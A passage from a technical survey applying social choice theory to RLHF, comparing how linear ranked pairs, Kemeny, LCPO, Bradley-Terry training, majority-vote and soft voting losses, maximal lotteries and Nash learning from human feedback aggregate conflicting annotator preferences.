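2. Take the next preference and use a linear program like LCPO's to look for a θ that satisfies it and every preference already accepted.
3. Accept the preference if such a θ exists, and otherwise reject it.
4. After the last preference, return a θ that satisfies all the accepted ones.

With m candidates, this takes at most m(m − 1)/2 linear programs, or 45 for ten responses. Kemeny is much harder to compute. Madarasi proves that deciding whether any ranking has at most a given number of disagreements is NP-complete, even with three voters. The same holds for linear Kemeny in general, since every ranking is feasible if each candidate has its own feature.

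If no pair is tied, the accepted preferences determine one complete ranking. Suppose that the procedure rejected "a over b". Then no θ that satisfies the accepted preferences puts a ahead. None can give a tie either, because a slight change to θ would then put a ahead without disturbing the others. So b ranks above a. The criteria follow:

- Margin priority: the procedure rejects a preference only if no θ combines it with accepted preferences, all of which have margins at least as large.
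- PO: unanimous preferences have a margin of 1 and come first. If at least one voter's ranking is feasible, that voter's parameter vector satisfies them all, so the procedure accepts them all.
- PMC: if the PMC ranking is feasible, a single θ satisfies every majority preference. The procedure never rejects one, so it returns that ranking.

If all margins differ, linear ranked pairs also has winner monotonicity, the fourth property that Ge and colleagues proved for LCPO. On the largest-margin pair where its result differs from any other feasible ranking, the result agrees with the majority, since otherwise the procedure would have accepted the majority's preference. If a voter now moves the winner up, majorities that the result agrees with can only grow, and majorities that it reverses can only shrink. The result therefore still agrees with the majority on the largest-margin pair where it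 differs from any other feasible ranking, so the whole ranking stays the same.

Unlike LCPO, linear ranked pairs always returns a ranking, because it skips any preference it can't satisfy. If no linear reward can satisfy all the unanimous preferences, the method has to reverse at least one of them, and which ones it reverses depends on the order in which it considers these tied preferences.

### A majority's favorite against two larger majorities

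Margin priority implies majority consistency when every ranking is available, but with a linear reward the two can conflict, as in an example with six candidates, three features and three groups of voters. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| Candidate | Features | Reward for 45% of voters, θ = (1, 1, 10) | Reward for 30%, θ = (1, −2, 10) | Reward for 25%, θ = (−2, 1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
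| b | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| c | (ε, 0, −1) | −9.9 | −9.9 | −10.2 |
| d | (0, 0, −1) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| e | (0, ε, −2) | −19.9 | −20.2 | −19.9 |
| f | (0, 0, −2) | −20 | −20 | −20 |

All voters rank a and b above c and d, and these above e and f. They disagree only within the three pairs:

| Majority preference | Support | Margin | What it requires of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over d | 75% | 0.5 | θ₁ > 0 |
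| e over f | 70% | 0.4 | θ₂ > 0 |
| a over b | 55% | 0.1 | θ₁ + θ₂ < 0 |

Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. The majority ranking a, b, c, d, e, f is therefore infeasible, even though it contains no cycle and each voter's own ranking is feasible.

More than half of the voters rank a first, so majority consistency requires a to come first. But margin priority requires b to come first, because a rule that respects the unanimous preferences and the majorities of 75% and 70% can't also respect the 55% majority. So no rule for linear rewards can satisfy both criteria on every profile. The same example rules out combining margin priority with Condorcet consistency, since a beats every other candidate.

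| Rule | Ranking | Majority reversed |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO | a, b, c, d, f, e | 70% |
| Linear ranked pairs | b, a, c, d, e, f | 55% |
| Linear Kemeny | b, a, c, d, e, f | 55% |

Adding margins and taking them in order of size give the same ranking here, with b first. That ranking dominates every other feasible ranking in Nehring and Pivato's sense, so every rule in their family returns it. Majority consistency therefore conflicts with the general idea of comparing majorities by size.

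LCPO fills the ranking from the top, so it reverses the majority on the pair it reaches last, regardless of that majority's size. Here it reverses the 70% majority and keeps the 75% one. If c and d changed places with e and f, it would reverse the 75% majority.

The best argument for keeping a in first place is that the top of the ranking matters most in RLHF. With the gaps of about 10 in the table, the trained model would hardly ever produce c, d, e or f. The order of two responses that users will hardly ever see seems a poor reason to overrule 55% of voters on which response is best. Nehring and Pivato set this case aside when they assumed that all pairs matter equally.

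A reward model also has to score new responses. The preference for e over f shows that 70% of voters value the second feature. A reward that ranks f above e has a negative θ₂, so it will penalize that feature everywhere, including in good responses to other prompts. Ranking b above a also affects new responses, but when two responses differ in the same direction as a and b, it goes against only 55% of voters. Margin priority is therefore more convincing than majority consistency when the sampled responses represent many others, and less convincing when only the sampled responses matter.

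The example also weakens Tideman's argument when rewards are linear. Every voter ranks c and d next to each other, so they are clones. Without d, the ranking a, b, c, e, f agrees with every majority and is feasible, so PMC requires a to come first. With d added, margin priority puts b first. So no rule for linear rewards can satisfy PMC, margin priority and independence of clones together.

Linear ranked pairs still ignores repeated preferences, so adding a response does not change the result if it has exactly the same features as an old one and voters compare it with the others in the same way. The result changed here because d differed slightly from c, so voters faced a question about the first feature for the first time.

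### How the BT loss decides the same conflict

The number ε doesn't affect any voter's ranking as long as it is positive and below 3. It does affect BT training. Increasing θ₃ drives the loss on the unanimous pairs towards zero, so the three disputed pairs alone determine θ₁ and θ₂. Setting the derivatives of their loss to zero gives two conditions:

σ(θ₁ + θ₂) = 0.45 + ε · (0.75 − σ(εθ₁)),

σ(εθ₁) − σ(εθ₂) = 0.05.

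Candidate b overtakes a when θ₁ + θ₂ = 0. At that point θ₂ = −θ₁, so the second condition gives σ(εθ₁) = 0.525. The first then becomes 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.225ε, and ε = 2/9, or about 0.22. These are the fitted reward gaps for three values of ε:

| ε | r(a) − r(b) | r(c) − r(d) | r(e) − r(f) | Majorities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 70% |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.07 | 55% and 70% |
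| 1 | −0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 55% |

BT training gives the same ranking as LCPO below 2/9 and the same ranking as linear ranked pairs above about 0.64. Between these values, it reverses two majorities, although reversing either one alone would be enough.

The switches happen because ε scales the effect of θ on the reward gaps between c and d and between e and f. When ε is small, those gaps stay small for any moderate θ, so respecting the two larger majorities hardly lowers the loss. The training result therefore depends on the distance between two responses in the model's internal representation, which no annotator saw or voted on. LCPO and linear ranked pairs give the same ranking for all these values of ε because they use the features only to check which preferences are compatible.

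### How large a majority is always safe

Large enough majorities can never conflict with each other. If each voter's ranking comes from a parameter vector in d dimensions, one linear reward can respect every preference that more than d/(d + 1) of the voters share.

The proof uses Helly's theorem, which Edouard Helly proved in 1913 and which *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) applies to elections. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then by Helly's theorem all the sets in the collection share a point.

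1. For each preference of a over b, take the set of parameter vectors that give a the higher reward. This is one side of a plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions), so it is convex.
2. Pick any d + 1 of the preferences. Fewer than 1/(d + 1) of the voters oppose each one, so the voters who oppose at least one of them are fewer than all the voters.
3. Some voter therefore shares all d + 1 preferences, and that voter's parameter vector lies in all d + 1 sets.
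4. By Helly's theorem, some parameter vector lies in all the sets and so satisfies all the preferences.

Linear ranked pairs takes these preferences first, so it accepts every one of them. The profile with 501 voters has four features, so the threshold is 80%. Linear ranked pairs therefore keeps the preference of 500 voters for M over P1, as well as the preferences that 401 voters (80.04%) share. It can reverse only preferences that 301 voters share, and the extra voter's ballot no longer removes the other 500 voters' protection. Linear Kemeny has no such threshold, since it can reverse even a unanimous preference.

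The bound is tight. In two dimensions, take three pairs of candidates whose feature differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and three equal groups of voters with parameter vectors (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Each group prefers the first candidate in two of the three pairs, so the first candidate in each pair has the support of exactly 2/3 of voters. But the three differences add up to zero, so the three reward gaps do too, and they can't all be positive. The same construction works in any dimension d, with d + 1 differences that add up to zero and d + 1 groups that each oppose the majority on a different pair.

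For realistic reward models, the threshold is close to unanimity. Small language models represent a text with 768 numbers, so the threshold is 768/769, or about 99.87%. With 4,096 numbers, it is about 99.98%. At d = 768, the guarantee goes beyond PO only if there are at least 770 voters. With fewer, a single dissenter brings a preference down to the threshold or below.

The threshold is lower when there are few candidates. The feature differences between m candidates span at most m − 1 dimensions, so m − 1 can replace d if it is smaller. For ten responses, any preferences that more than 90% share are compatible. This helps only if those ten responses are the whole dataset, because a reward model has to fit responses to many prompts with the same parameters, and each prompt adds candidates.

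If every ranking is available and all pairs have large majorities, a lower level is enough. Madarasi uses the classical fact that majorities can't form a cycle if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair. A linear reward has no comparable guarantee. The earlier example of the compromise candidate M shows this when it is extended to ten features and ten voters, who each put a different P candidate first and M second. At least nine of the ten voters agree on every pair, and the majorities form a ranking with M at the top, but no linear reward can put M first.

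Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the same fraction in a different problem. Voters choose a point in an m-dimensional convex set, such as a combination of policies, and he asked when some point cannot be voted out. Such a point is guaranteed to exist for all well-behaved preferences exactly when replacing it takes more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. His result guarantees one stable choice, whereas the result for linear rewards guarantees that many separate preferences are compatible.

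A related theorem extends the guarantee to responses that nobody has ranked. Any finite set of points in d dimensions has a centerpoint, a point such that every half-space containing it also contains at least 1/(d + 1) of the set. Let θ* be a centerpoint of the voters' parameter vectors. If θ* did not rank response a above response b, the half-space of vectors that favor b at least as strongly as θ* does would contain at least 1/(d + 1) of the voters, and none of them would prefer a. So θ* respects every preference that more than d/(d + 1) of the voters share, whether or not the two responses were in the data. Linear ranked pairs guarantees this only for the ranked candidates. But finding a centerpoint requires the voters' parameter vectors, which developers can only estimate.

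### Ties and sampling noise

Margin priority depends on which of two majorities is larger, and this is often impossible to determine from real feedback. If five annotators judge each pair, the only possible margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so at least fifteen pairs have the same margin, and the result can depend on the order in which a rule considers them.

Tideman's original rule declares a tie among all candidates that win under some order of the tied pairs, so it is not completely independent of clones. *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) gives an example with nine voters and seven candidates in which one candidate can win only if an unrelated candidate has a clone. The paper fixes this by using a single voter's ranking to order the tied pairs, first by the candidate that voter ranks higher in each pair and then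 by the other one. If developers pick that voter at random, two runs on the same data can produce different rewards.

Leximax handles ties by respecting as many of the tied preferences as possible, which seems fairer but can be hard to compute. In Madarasi's hardest cases, three voters split two to one on every pair, so all margins are equal. Computing Leximax then means finding the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities, which is the Kemeny problem.

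Sampling noise can put the margins in the wrong order even without ties. In the six-candidate example, suppose developers ask ten randomly chosen annotators about a and b and another ten about e and f. The 55% majority looks larger than the 70% majority about 17% of the time, and the two look equal another 14% of the time. With 100 annotators for each pair, the order is wrong only about 1% of the time.

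Such an error is less serious than getting the direction of a majority wrong. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, studied a procedure that takes questions in an arbitrary order and follows the majority on each one unless earlier decisions rule that out. They proved that, whatever the order, no other feasible result agrees with the majority on all the same questions and on at least one more. In the six-candidate example, the rule reverses only the disputed majority preference that comes last. Noise in the margins therefore affects which majority the rule reverses but never makes it reverse two, whereas BT training reverses two at ε = 0.4.

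When only one annotator judges each pair, every observed margin is 1, so developers cannot tell from the margins which majorities are larger. They would have to estimate the margins instead. For example, they could fit a parameter vector to each annotator's answers, as Ge and colleagues suggest for LCPO, and then count how many of the fitted vectors favor each response. Unlike LCPO, linear ranked pairs also needs these estimates to put the majorities in the right order, which takes more data when two conflicting majorities are close in size.

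## Third view: keep training on a loss and change the data or the loss

LCPO and linear ranked pairs both rank a fixed list of candidates by solving a series of linear programs, whereas developers train reward models by minimizing a loss over a large set of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore look for guarantees that developers can get while still training this way. Developers can then change either the comparisons or the loss. Changing the comparisons can restore PO for linear rewards, but only under strong assumptions. Changing the loss can guarantee PMC, but no loss proposed so far guarantees PO for linear rewards.

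### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy also change who the voters are, treating each principle for judging responses as a voter. In 2022, Anthropic had annotators judge responses on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For its Constitutional AI method, Anthropic then listed such principles and had a language model judge which of two responses follows a principle better.

Three voters are unanimous far more often than a hundred. If each voter were equally likely to prefer either response, independently of the others, three would be unanimous on a quarter of all pairs and ten on about 0.2%. A model can also easily judge the same pair on every principle, so complete votes are realistic here, although human annotators rarely supply them.

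Each principle i has a vector v_i and favors a over b when ⟨v_i, a − b⟩ > 0. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent some concepts as directions in their feature space. Hollender and Kraiczy treat it as a simplification.

### Unanimity in every direction

LCPO can fail the stricter version of PO that Hollender and Kraiczy propose, which covers every difference in features and not just those in the data. Formally, a vector θ satisfies PO over the whole feature space if, for every direction x,

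⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for every voter i implies ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0.

If the voters agree on at least one direction, PO in this sense holds exactly when θ is a weighted sum of the v_i with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Any such sum satisfies PO because its reward gap is the same weighted sum of the voters' gaps. For any other θ, there is a direction that all voters prefer but whose reward gap under θ is not positive.

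### Evenly spread comparisons restore PO

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that minimizing the loss satisfies PO over the whole space if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, every feature difference has length 1, and every voter judges every comparison. The result also requires that at least two voters have different directions and that the loss function ℓ is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0. The BT loss meets these conditions on ℓ.

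1. Since the data look the same from every direction, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to v_i. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss.
2. Suppose θ fails on some direction x that all voters prefer. Then some combination of θ and x has the same length as θ and a smaller angle to every v_i. It lowers every voter's loss, so θ was not optimal.
3. A minimum exists because voters with different directions penalize very long vectors. It isn't the zero vector, because a small step in any direction that all voters prefer lowers the loss.

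For the BT loss, the solution is simple enough to write down. At the minimum, the average of x · σ(⟨θ, x⟩) over all directions equals the average of x times the share of voters who prefer x. By symmetry, the first average points along θ, and each voter contributes a term along v_i to the second. So θ points in the direction of

Σ w_i · v_i / ‖v_i‖,

where w_i is the voter's share of the votes. Training averages the voters' directions.

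In the six-candidate example of Ge and colleagues, two voters have the vector (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0). Training on the six candidates ranks c above c′, although all three voters prefer c′. Training on evenly spread comparisons instead gives a θ that points along (−0.17, 0.65), which ranks c′ above c.

### PMC still fails

The same θ ranks the candidates b′, b, a′, a, c′, c, while the majority ranking is a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. θ therefore reverses all six pairs among a, a′, b and b′, each of which has a two-to-one majority. The original fit reversed none of these. Spreading the comparisons evenly corrects the one unanimous preference but reverses six majority preferences, even though the vector (1, 4) would respect all seven.

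Hollender and Kraiczy prove that every strictly convex loss of the kind above violates PMC in this setting. If more than half of the voters share one vector, PMC over all directions requires θ to point in that vector's direction. Their proof uses two groups of voters with perpendicular vectors. When the groups are equal in size, the θ that minimizes the loss lies halfway between the two vectors. It moves gradually as one group grows, so it does not yet point in the larger group's direction when that group first gains a majority, as PMC requires. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that PMC is desirable in this setting.

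The revised paper establishes only PO. Hollender and Kraiczy wrote in their earlier ICLR 2026 abstract that uniform data recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" and did not exclude PMC, and Dong and colleagues cite the paper for both PO and PMC.

### PO fails if length depends on direction

Hollender and Kraiczy show that even Pareto optimality can fail when directions are uniform but lengths are not. Their example uses the Bradley-Terry loss with two groups of voters and lengths that follow an ellipse.

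For instance, let the ellipse be twice as tall as it is wide, so that vertical differences are twice as long as horizontal ones. Let 60% of voters have a vector at 45° to the horizontal and 40% have one at 224°, almost directly opposite. PO allows θ anywhere from 45° to 224°, but BT training puts θ at about 40°, so it reverses every preference on which the two groups agree.

Such preferences are rare because the groups agree on only about one direction in 180. The failure occurs only when voters are almost completely opposed. If the two groups' vectors had the same lengths but lay along the axes of the ellipse, PO would hold. Principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, but hardly ever on 99% of pairs.

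### What a developer would have to do

The easiest step is to normalize each feature difference by dividing it by its length before computing the loss. This doesn't change which response any voter prefers. In the six-candidate example, BT training then gives θ ≈ (0.27, 1.14), which matches the majority ranking on all fifteen pairs, because the comparison of c′ with c now counts as much as any other. But the repair fails if annotators compare a, a′, b and b′ with one another ten times as often as they compare the other pairs. In that case, θ becomes about (0.63, 0.76) and c is ahead again.

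Developers would therefore need to balance the directions too. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Developers could then give less weight to comparisons in overrepresented directions and collect new ones where coverage is missing. Halpern and colleagues already describe a similar reweighting for near-duplicate responses. Their BT loss weights each response by the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, so twenty paraphrases together count little more than one response. This makes an unrestricted reward robust to such duplicates.

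Nobody has worked out how many comparisons a linear reward would need. Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, and a developer can't request a response with chosen features. Some directions in the feature space may not match the difference between any two texts that a model would write. Hollender and Kraiczy themselves ask whether the feature space has a natural standard of evenness.

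BT training also satisfies PO over all directions on any data that a single linear map would make even, such as feature differences that follow a multivariate normal distribution. This is because stretching the feature space doesn't affect PO over all directions, provided the voters' vectors change to match. The ellipse above doesn't qualify, because actually stretching the space would also have made vertical directions more common. Normalizing stretched data can do harm, because it evens out the lengths but leaves the directions uneven.

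When the voters are principles, a simpler option is to train one linear reward per principle and add them up. Hollender and Kraiczy note that some developers already train separate objectives and combine them later. If each principle's ranking is feasible and nothing limits the size of the parameters, each reward ranks every pair in the data as its principle does. Any sum with positive weights then respects all unanimous preferences in the data, however uneven the comparisons are. This doesn't work for human annotators who each judge only a few pairs, although a guarantee from better data would be most useful for them.

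### Training on majority votes

The other approach keeps the data and changes the loss. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose fitting the BT loss to the majority's preference on each pair. Ge and colleagues had considered this for linear rewards, but here the reward is unrestricted. A small penalty on the squared rewards again ensures that a minimum exists. The derivation is the same as for Borda under ordinary BT training, except that each pairwise support is now 1 or 0, so the sum for candidate a is its number of wins. This gives the Copeland rule, so the method satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

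It discards the size of each majority, so it does not satisfy margin priority. In the earlier four-candidate vote where Kemeny and ranked pairs disagreed, A and B have two wins each, so the reward would rate them equally, even though A beats B by 11 votes, the largest margin in the profile.

Xiao and colleagues present this as a cleaner way than LCPO to get the same properties. But Ge and colleagues designed LCPO for linear rewards, and in that setting the majority-vote loss satisfies only PMC and, like every C1 rule, violates PO on some profiles.

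### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary RLHF works well despite violating so many criteria. A second label would double the cost of a comparison, so developers usually buy only one. Each pair's recorded vote is then 1 to 0, which makes the BT loss the same as the majority-vote loss. With an unrestricted reward, this loss satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

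These guarantees concern the recorded labels, which can differ from what most annotators prefer. In the colour example, suppose that developers ask one randomly chosen person about each pair. All five people prefer red to green, but the other two answers can go either way:

| Resulting ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Blue, red, green (the majority ranking) | 36% |
| Red, blue, green | 24% |
| Red, green, blue | 16% |
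| All three tied | 24% |

When the labels form a cycle, red and green get equal rewards, which violates PO. Xiao and colleagues prove that PO can fail with single labels and illustrate this with one annotator whose answers are cyclic. The colour example shows that PO can also fail when every annotator is consistent, because different people answer different questions.

Shared parameters weaken the result further. Suppose 1,000 prompts offer the same choice of colors, with almost the same features each time. About 600 of the 1,000 blue-red labels favor blue, and all 1,000 red-green labels favor red. The reward model can't fit each prompt separately, so the single labels together estimate the vote shares. The fit approaches ordinary BT training on those shares, which puts red first. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice largely incidental, and a model that generalizes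 across prompts may not have it.

### Smooth versions of Copeland and Kemeny

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses to imitate particular voting rules while remaining smooth enough for gradient descent. For one vote on a pair, let Δ be the reward gap, and let y be 1 if the voter prefers the first candidate and −1 otherwise. The two losses are

soft Kemeny: σ(−yΔ/τ),

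soft Copeland: −y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

The numbers τ and β set how sharply the loss changes near a tie, and λ penalizes large gaps.

As τ approaches zero, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each vote the reward contradicts and 0 for each vote it matches. An and colleagues prove that minimizing it then gives the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with the votes. With an unrestricted reward, this is the Kemeny rule. With a linear reward, it is linear Kemeny, which satisfies PMC but violates PO and majority consistency in the example with twenty candidates.

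Despite its name, the soft Copeland loss gives larger majorities more weight, whereas Copeland ignores their size. Averaged over the voters, y becomes the majority margin, so the loss for a pair is the margin times −tanh[…] plus the penalty. An and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss gives the right winner for a single pair, and that a soft score computed from the fitted rewards approaches a count of wins under those rewards. Neither result shows that the fitted rewards follow the voters' Copeland scores.

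With an unrestricted reward, the ranking depends on λ. When λ is close to zero, large gaps carry almost no penalty, so minimizing the loss gives the Kemeny ranking, which respects the largest possible sum of margins. When λ is large, the gaps stay small and the tanh term is nearly linear, so each candidate's reward is proportional to the sum of its margins, which gives the Borda ranking. In the colour example, a small λ puts blue first and a large λ puts red first.

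| Loss | Guaranteed with an unrestricted reward | Guaranteed with a linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| BT on all votes, pairs compared equally often | PO | Neither PO nor PMC |
| BT on majority votes | PO, PMC, Condorcet and majority consistency | PMC |
| Soft Kemeny, τ near zero | PO, PMC, Condorcet and majority consistency | PMC |
| Soft Copeland, λ near zero | PO, PMC, Condorcet and majority consistency | PMC |
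| Soft Copeland, large λ | PO | Neither PO nor PMC |

This differs from An and colleagues' table. It lists linear Kemeny as satisfying PO, which Ge and colleagues disproved. It also lists soft Kemeny as satisfying Condorcet consistency but not majority consistency, although Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency.

In their experiments with five, seven or nine candidates, soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when preferences came from a mixture of groups, and BT training often did not. Each candidate had its own freely adjustable reward, so the experiments can't show how the losses behave with shared parameters.

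Neither loss is convex, so gradient descent may stop short of the minimum. If a reward has a pair in the wrong order by 5τ, the gradient of the soft Kemeny loss on that pair is about 1/38 as large as on a tied pair, whereas the gradient of the BT loss grows with the size of the error. An and colleagues make claims only about the minimum, not about whether training reaches it.

None of these losses satisfies margin priority, but a variant of soft Kemeny could come close. Developers could train on majority votes and multiply the loss for each pair by a high power p of its margin. With τ near zero, this would give the p-ordering of Aazami and Bray restricted to feasible rankings. On any given profile with distinct margins, that ordering matches linear ranked pairs if p is large enough. Estimating the margins would require several labels per pair, and no fixed p would guarantee PO.

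## Fourth view: do not force the feedback into one ranking

LCPO, linear ranked pairs and the modified losses all give each response one reward, and rewards always form a ranking. When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking contradicts at least one of them. The fourth view is that asking for a ranking is a mistake. A language model answers by sampling, so it needs a probability for each response, and some voting rules return probabilities directly.

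Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on the cyclic colour preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla. After RLHF, a small language model answered "green" almost every time, although the cycle gives no reason to favour any colour. A model trained with a method that aims for a probability distribution gave each colour about a third of the time.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery assigns each candidate a probability. To compare lotteries p and q, draw one candidate from each and take the average majority margin:

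Σ p(a) · q(b) · margin(a over b).

The lottery p is maximal if this average is at least zero for every q. Equivalently, p is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name a candidate and the first player's payoff is the majority margin of their candidate over the other's. Germain Kreweras described such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, and can be found with a linear program.

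In the 100-voter cycle, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. A maximal lottery must not lose on average to any single candidate, which gives three conditions:

- Against A: 0.1 · p(C) ≥ 0.3 · p(B)
- Against B: 0.3 · p(A) ≥ 0.2 · p(C)
- Against C: 0.2 · p(B) ≥ 0.1 · p(A)

Together they allow only one solution, in which all three hold with equality. It gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2.

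Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by the largest margin, and C beats A. Ranked pairs puts C last on the same votes.

Two of the earlier guarantees carry over:

- A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, because any other lottery loses to it on average.
- A candidate that everyone ranks below some other candidate gets none. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Moving b's probability to a would produce a lottery that beats the original, since a does at least as well as b against every candidate and strictly better against a and b themselves.

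If the model can set each probability freely, the lottery also avoids conflicts that a linear reward creates. It gives probability 1 to the compromise candidate M, a Condorcet winner that no linear reward can put first. It also gives probability 1 to candidate a in the six-candidate example where majority consistency and margin priority conflict, because a lottery doesn't have to order c, d, e and f.

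If two groups of voters produce the same maximal lottery, merging their data produces it too, because the combined margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. LCPO lacks the corresponding property for rankings. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that maximal lotteries are essentially the only rule that combines this property with a strong form of clone independence.

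*Deviation Ratings* (2025) also describes maximal lotteries as the first method shown to satisfy both independence of clones and IIA. But IIA here applies to the collective comparison of two lotteries, which depends only on the candidates in them and may be cyclic. It doesn't apply to the candidates' probabilities. If B drops out of the 100-voter cycle, C's probability rises from 1/2 to 1 and A's falls from 1/3 to 0, although no voter has changed their mind about A and C.

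### Nash learning from human feedback

Listing every possible response and solving a linear program is impossible for a language model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a training method that aims at the same equilibrium. Instead of a reward model, developers fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. They then look for the policy (the model's distribution over responses) whose responses do best against the strongest opposing policy:

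max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that annotators who are indifferent choose at random. They used a variant called self-play preference optimization, which repeats three steps:

1. Sample several responses from the current model.
2. Score each response by its average probability of being preferred to the others in the sample.
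3. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The result is the average of the models from all rounds, since a single model can keep chasing its opponent around a cycle.

The scores in the second step resemble Borda scores, but the set of answers being compared changes during training. In the example with five people and three colours, red's lead in Borda score depends on its wins over green. Once the model rarely answers "green", that lead disappears and blue's majority over red decides the outcome. In the experiment, RLHF gave red nearly all the probability, while self-play gave it to blue. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue as well.

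The experiment confirms the theory for three one-word answers. The researchers took the preference probabilities directly from 2,048 comparisons instead of fitting a preference model, and drew a tenth of each training batch evenly from the three colours. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method handles responses that nobody has compared.

### What regularization does to the guarantee

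In practice, developers also penalize each policy for moving away from the reference model, with a weight τ on the KL divergence. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, writes as

p(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/τ),

where R(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a response drawn from p itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who choose better options more often but not always. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, the result for the 100-voter cycle is:

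| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| τ = 0.008 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| None | 33% | 17% | 50% |

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* used τ = 0.008 in its main comparisons. The stronger penalty changes which answer is most likely.

It can also preserve a response that everyone rejects. Suppose there are only two responses, all annotators prefer the first, and the reference model gives the second 99.9% of the probability. After training, the second still gets 87% with τ = 0.1, but its probability falls to almost zero with τ = 0.008.

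In general, the regularized policy wins at least 1/2 − τ · ln(1/π_ref(y)) of its comparisons against a model that always answers y. For τ = 0.008 and a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the bound is 39%, so the policy could lose to this response. A particular hundred-word response often has such a small reference probability that the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful for kinds of answers, because the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer are added together.

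### What a limited policy does to it

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that one of its algorithms, Nash-MD, converges to the regularized equilibrium when the policy can set each response's probability separately. A neural network can't do this because its response probabilities depend on shared parameters, so the problems of limited reward models can return.

In the seven-candidate version of the example with M, the maximal lottery gives M all the probability. But a policy can give M at most about 19% if the logarithm of each candidate's probability has to be a linear function of its three features, plus a constant.

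Shared parameters can also reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose four prompts each have a short and a long answer. Everyone prefers the short answer on the first prompt, and 80% prefer the long one on each of the others. If the model has to use the same probability of a long answer for all four prompts, long answers win 60% of comparisons on average. The equilibrium is therefore to always give the long answer, including on the first prompt.

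### Matching the shares of the population

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without ties, the unregularized equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three responses. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it protects a minority only when majority preferences form a cycle. If there are two answers and 51% of people prefer one, the equilibrium always gives that answer, even though 49% prefer the other.

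Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the probabilities to reflect how many people like each response best. They require four properties:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in some voters' rankings never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers a to b, then a gets at least as much probability as b. This is weaker than PO, because it allows both to get none.
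- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least α times the share of voters who rank it first. The number α must be positive but can depend on the profile.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if voters with the same favourite misreport their other preferences, the probability of that favourite stays below a limit that depends on the size of the group. The limit reaches 1 only if the group includes everyone.

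Picking a random voter and returning that voter's favourite satisfies all four. But you can't tell from pairwise data how many voters rank each response first. If a third of voters rank 1 > 2 > 3, a third 2 > 1 > 3 and a third 3 > 1 > 2, the pairwise results are the same as if two thirds ranked 1 > 2 > 3 and one third 3 > 2 > 1. Yet a third of voters rank response 2 first in the first case, and none do in the second.

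Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each response's share of first places. For a response a, this limit, u(a), is its lowest pairwise support against any other response, since everyone who ranks a first prefers it to every alternative. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its limit. The rule satisfies the four properties, with α equal to 1 divided by the sum of all the u values. A group with a share w of the voters can never push its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

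In the example with five people and three colours, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. The probabilities are therefore 60%, 40% and 0%, which match the first-place shares.

### The parameter β

Proportional alignment is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. With two responses and a 51% majority, one criterion requires the majority's response every time and the other requires that the minority's sometimes appears. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by making the probability of a proportional to

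u(a) · e^(β · u(a)).

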